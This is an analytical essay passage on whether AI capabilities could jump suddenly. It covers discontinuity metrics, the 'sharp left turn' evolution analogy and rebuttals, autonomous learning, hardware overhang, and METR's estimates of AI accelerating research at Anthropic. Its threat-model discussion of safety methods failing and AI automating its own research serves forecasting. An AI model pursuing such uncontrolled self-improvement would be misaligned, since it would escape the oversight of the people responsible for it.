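If a two-level method did beat the single-run baseline, AI capabilities might jump, or they might continue along an already steep trend. Telling these apart requires a measure of how far an advance departs from the trend.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts (2019), a research project that looked for sudden advances in the history of technology, measures a discontinuity in years of earlier progress:

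size = (progress since the last record ÷ earlier progress per year) − years since the last record

If a record has been rising by 2 points a year and a new record a year later is 30 points higher, the size of the discontinuity is 30 / 2 − 1 = 14 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of ten years "substantial" and one of a hundred years "large". Because the formula subtracts the elapsed time, a field that stalls for a century and then returns to its earlier trend in one step has no discontinuity.

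Across 37 trends, the project's researchers found ten events that clearly put a technology more than a century ahead of its previous trend. For example, explosives took about a thousand years to go from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by the same measure. But the researchers deliberately looked for such cases, so their count doesn't show how common jumps are. AlexNet, the network that transformed image recognition in 2012, was only a few years ahead of its trend.

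Steady progress can also produce a jump. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the record for passenger ships. Planes had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't affect the record for crossing until one could fly far enough. A learning method could likewise improve for years on small models and affect the most capable systems only once it works at full scale.

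For AI, one possible measure is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training method. Suppose it grows tenfold a year. A method that is twice as efficient then puts a developer about four months ahead. VeLO's fourfold speed-up on small tasks would be worth about seven months if it held for large models. A ten-year discontinuity would require a method about ten billion times as efficient.

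Thresholds of ten and a hundred years of progress suit bridges and ships better than AI. A hundredfold gain in efficiency would count as only two years of progress, but a developer that made that gain in a week could get far ahead of rivals and regulators.

### The argument from evolution

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute introduced the phrase "sharp left turn" in 2022 for a point at which an AI system's abilities quickly extend to many new fields while the methods that had kept it safe stop working. Supporters of the idea often argue by analogy with human evolution. Natural selection, a slow outer process, built brains that learn much faster than selection does, and those brains produced science and industry in a tiny fraction of evolutionary time. Supporters argue that gradient descent could similarly build an inner process that gains abilities much faster than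 gradient descent can add them.

Quintin Pope replied in 2023 that the human leap had a specific cause that AI training lacks: culture let some of what people learned survive their deaths. Brains learn all the time, while evolution changes genes only once a generation. In most animals, what the brain has learned is lost at death, and the next generation starts again from what its genes provide.

Pope estimates that a brain updates twice a second for 20 years, or about 1.2 billion times per generation, while genes update once. If only one part in 10,000 of this learning passes into culture, that is still equivalent to more than 100,000 updates, so culture would advance roughly 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. The calculation assumes that a brain update and a generation of natural selection are equally informative, which is a guess, though Pope thinks brain updates are probably more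 informative. The exact share passed on matters much less, because it would have to fall to about one part in a billion before culture was no faster than genes.

On this account, the leap did not require a sudden improvement in brains. Brains had improved smoothly and were already learning an enormous amount, but almost none of that learning passed to the next generation.

Pope thinks AI training has no comparable waste because gradient descent changes the model's own weights at every step and keeps the result. Developers do run a kind of outer loop when they try out designs and settings, but Pope doubts that all the tuning for GPT-4 used as much compute as the final training run. Developers also discard old models when they train new ones, but this wastes little because each new model uses so much more compute. If each used ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together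 would have used about 11% of the newest one's compute, so even reusing all of it perfectly would bring only a small gain.

To repeat the human leap, a developer would have to give an inner learner billions of times as much compute as the outer loop and then delete that learner after each outer step. Pope considers even a ratio of several hundred implausible because it would use compute so inefficiently. He cites MAML, whose inner loop used 10 to 40 times as much compute as its outer loop, although Raghu and colleagues later did about as well with almost no inner loop. Pope thinks AI developers have already made their equivalent of the human leap by putting their compute into one large model instead of millions of small ones.

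### What culture needed besides survival

Commenters on Pope's essay objected that many other animals learn from their parents. By Pope's arithmetic, passing on even a tiny share of what they learned should have set off the same explosion in those species, but it didn't. One commenter suggested that what matters is whether each generation passes on more than it received. People can describe a lion hunt to someone who has never seen one, whereas a young lion has to watch one to learn.

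Suppose each generation adds one unit of knowledge to what it inherits and passes on a share r of the total. The total then settles at 1/(1 − r) units, which is 2 units if half survives, 10 if 90% survives and 100 if 99% survives. If everything survives, the total never stops growing. In this simple model, animals with poor transmission would accumulate only a small, fixed amount of knowledge, and a modest improvement in transmission, such as from 90% to 99%, could raise that limit tenfold.

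Even so, the total in this model never grows by more than one unit per generation. For growth to accelerate, knowledge must also make further learning faster. Self-editing would have to meet the same two conditions, better retention and faster learning, for its gains to accumulate, and SEAL has met neither.

Another commenter listed rival explanations for the human leap, including an arms race to outwit other people and selection for cooperation. If nobody knows the cause, evolution is weak evidence for a jump in AI. Pope's cultural explanation is then uncertain too, but his point that AI training wastes much less learning doesn't depend on it.

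### High ratios without a jump

Learned optimizers are a good test because their designers built the lopsided arrangement Pope describes, with many inner steps for each outer update. Celo2 takes 50 inner steps per outer update. VeLO's unrolls lasted up to 200,000 steps, and in the first phase each outer update used 131,072 tasks. If those early runs averaged 1,000 steps, one outer update used about 131 million inner steps, roughly a tenth of the brain updates Pope estimates for a human generation. VeLO's meta-training also discarded every network it trained.

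A high ratio matters only if the discarded learners knew something their successors could use. Human lifetimes all take place in much the same world, so one person's discovery about fire or medicine is useful to the next person. But a network that has learned to classify images 16 pixels across has almost nothing to pass on to a language model, so the ratio alone overstates how much could have been gained by keeping what such networks learned.

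In architecture search, ENAS kept the inner loop's work by reusing weights, which earlier methods had discarded, and this cut the compute for a search by more than 1,000 times. Such a sudden gain would be expected from Pope's account, but it was only in the efficiency of the search, not in the quality of the networks it found.

ELO also keeps partly trained networks so that it can train a learned optimizer on the late stages of a training run. But it doesn't transfer knowledge from one task to another, and it produced an ordinary improvement.

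Everyday use of language models probably resembles evolution's waste of learning more closely. A model may work out how to solve a hard problem during a long session, and that learning is lost when the session ends unless someone saves it. Unlike the weights of VeLO's tiny classifiers, it would be useful to the next session. Developers can recover some of it by training later models on records of such work.

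### Autonomous learning as a missing ability

In a 2023 comment on Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes argued that language models lacked the ability to keep improving without outside data. Mathematicians locked in a building with pens and paper for a month, he wrote, would come out knowing more mathematics. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself board games, kept improving the longer it trained on its own games. But training language models repeatedly on the same text soon stopped helping, and Byrnes expected that a model training on its own outputs in an endless loop would go wrong.

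Byrnes therefore proposed that a fast takeoff could begin when somebody gets this "autonomous learning" to work reliably in a general system. AlphaZero was one of the first systems of its type to work, and it became superhuman within days. The ability would also help in every field at once. This scenario differs from the sharp left turn that Pope criticizes, because it doesn't require an outer loop to produce a better inner learner by chance. People could design the learning algorithm, and Byrnes thinks they probably will.

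Another commenter replied that autonomous learning is not special unless data runs out. While there is plenty of text, developers will use whichever method gets the most capability from their compute, and in 2023 that was predicting the next token. The commenter guessed that learning without human data would be less efficient by a factor of under 100, and perhaps only about 5. A jump would then require an unusual sequence of events: data runs out, nobody finds even a mediocre substitute for years, and then somebody finds an excellent one. Developers could then suddenly use compute that had been going to waste, with an effect like a hundredfold increase in scale.

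Byrnes answered with the example of a researcher who has a week to think of a good experiment. The researcher can either read AI papers in random order, looking at each word for one second, or follow promising threads and stop to think, which is obviously better. The commenter agreed, but expected techniques for working in the second way to improve gradually, like other AI techniques.

Since then, part of the ability has come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability. Three showed strong evidence of acceleration: an index that combines many benchmarks, the length of task that AI agents complete half the time, and an index of mathematics tests. The acceleration seems to have come from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. This supports the commenter,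 since a steeper trend is a much smaller change than AlphaZero's leap.

But reasoning models learn in training runs that people set up, mostly on problems whose answers are easy to check. Byrnes meant a system that could keep building on its own discoveries in any field. Someone else in the discussion noted that a system can teach itself only where it judges answers better than it produces them. Mathematics and games meet this condition more easily than business strategy does, so autonomous learning will probably arrive in some fields well before others.

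SEAL, Doc-to-LoRA and their successors are the kind of mediocre early versions we would expect if progress were gradual. Their main weakness is retention, and the simple model of culture suggests a reason for caution, because a small improvement in retention could have a large effect. Raising the share of learning that survives from 90% to 99% might look like routine progress in a paper, but in that model it would increase the most a system can accumulate tenfold.

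### The hardware overhang

A jump could also come from the compute left over after training. If meta-training takes a great deal of compute but the resulting learner needs little, its developer has enough hardware to run many copies at once. Forecasters call this a hardware overhang.

DiscoRL used 2,048 TPU cores to discover the Disco103 rule, training 206 agents at a time. With the rule finished, the same cores could train at least 206 agents at once, each on a different game. If the learner were general enough to master a profession in one inner run, a developer with hardware for 1,000 parallel runs could train experts in 1,000 fields in the time it took to train one.

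But ordinary training leaves an overhang too. Training a language model with N weights on D tokens takes about 6·N·D operations, and generating one token takes about 2·N, so the compute used for training could generate about 3·D tokens. If a model was trained on 15 trillion tokens over 100 days, the same hardware could generate 45 trillion tokens in the next 100 days. At 50 tokens a second, one copy of the model would generate 432 million tokens in that time, so the hardware could run about 100,000 copies. The real number would be lower, because chips run less efficiently when generating text than when training.

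The overhang therefore isn't a reason to expect a jump from two-level training in particular. It also increases the amount of work done, not its quality, and the hardware would already have been in use. A company that replaces 100,000 copies of one model with 100,000 copies of a better one gains only the difference between the two. The gain would be sudden if the new model could do something valuable that the old one couldn't do at all, such as pooling what all the copies learn.

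### AI research agents as an outer loop

Pope's essay leaves open two other routes to a fast takeoff, in which AI systems either refine their own training data or do AI research. SEAL is a small-scale example of the first. Pope expects that route to be limited, because a system can improve its data only so far without running new experiments. AI systems that take the second route can run those experiments.

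AI research already has two levels. In the outer loop, researchers change how models learn, and each training run is an inner loop that tests a change. Researchers record what they learn in code, notes and papers. When AI agents do the research, the outer loop can also improve itself, because a company can use each new model to develop the next. In ASI-ARCH's architecture search, by contrast, the language models proposing designs never changed.

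METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's main index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before.

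Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that this figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

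This acceleration is small on AI Impacts' measure. A year at 1.9 times the old rate puts Anthropic 0.9 years ahead of its trend. Getting ten years ahead within one year would take 11 times the old rate. One model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 5.8 points above a trend that had been rising by 13.6 points a year, which put it about five months ahead.

Outsiders could also mistake a smooth acceleration for a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone would fit a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change in pace. Including Anthropic's internal models rules that out, because progress continues at the faster rate across them.

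Smooth progress can still be very fast. If the rate of progress doubled every year, three years would bring 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 years of progress at the original rate. But each year's progress would be only one year ahead of the trend set by the year before, so a forecaster who kept updating the trend would never record a substantial discontinuity.

### Whether the acceleration compounds

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of AI progress implies a much larger change in how fast researchers work. If half of progress comes from larger training runs and that half stays at the old pace, better methods have to arrive three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes both labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, research output grows with the square root of labor, so a two- to threefold speed-up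 takes four to nine times as much labor. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times as much labor.

Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more compute for experiments. In Tadepalli's model, progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. To double progress with compute fixed, labor has to grow about 3.5-fold, but it only has to double if compute doubles too. Allowing for the extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. This makes a sudden jump less likely, because a company can copy software in minutes but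 needs months or years to build data centers.

Waiting for results also slows research. In an example from the discussion of Pope's essay, a person takes a week to choose an experiment with a 50% chance of success, and an AI takes an hour to choose one with a 75% chance. If each experiment then requires a three-week training run, the AI achieves only about twice as many successes per day.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks the feedback loop into stages: more capable models supply more research labor, the labor adds to total research effort, and the effort produces more capable models. Davidson thinks METR's findings show that the first stage is much stronger than he had believed. They also rule out the view that a shortage of compute would prevent even a doubling of progress. But compute could become a bottleneck later, and some algorithms may show their advantage only in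 larger training runs. Davidson therefore became much more confident that AI will soon automate its own research, but only moderately more confident that there will be an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating afterwards.

Choosing experiments better would ease the compute bottleneck. In Tadepalli's model, getting twice as much out of the same compute would speed up progress by about 37%.

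Agents are still much better at some parts of research than at others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents are speeding up the company's research and where their performance remains uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that coding agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes Claude as matching or beating skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but lagging far behind them at choosing goals.

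These gaps make progress more gradual for now, because people still have to do what agents can't. Closing the last of them could speed up research a lot. If agents did 90% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go ten times as fast. At 99%, it would go a hundred times as fast, unless experiments became the bottleneck first.

### Early signs of each path

The table sets out four ways in which a shift to two-level methods could happen and what forecasters might see beforehand.

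| Path | Likely pace | Early signs |
|---|---|---|
| Learned components replace hand-designed ones | Gradual | A learned optimizer beats Muon on models above a billion weights and keeps its lead on larger ones |
| AI agents take over AI research | Gradual at first, then possibly very fast | Progress keeps accelerating after allowing for compute, and each gain takes fewer experiments |
| Models build lasting knowledge from their own work | Gradual or sudden | Old abilities survive many updates, while further gains take less and less compute |
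| A method's advantage grows with scale | Sudden, if nobody tests it on large models early | The method gains on its rivals at each larger size, even while it still loses to them |

Replacing components one at a time is the slowest path because each one adds little. Measured against tenfold growth a year, an optimizer that is 1.4 times as efficient brings less than two months of progress. Several such gains could add up, but developers would probably adopt them one by one.

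A method whose advantage appears only at large scale is harder to spot in advance, because researchers usually drop designs that lose in small tests. Forecasters should therefore track how a method's lead changes with model size, not just whether it wins. Apart from in-context learning, only Hope showed a lead that grew with model size, and its developers tested just two sizes.

Lasting learning and automated research both depend on what happens inside AI companies, so the public may see signs of either late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published that conclusion in November, after months of access to internal data that other forecasters don't have.
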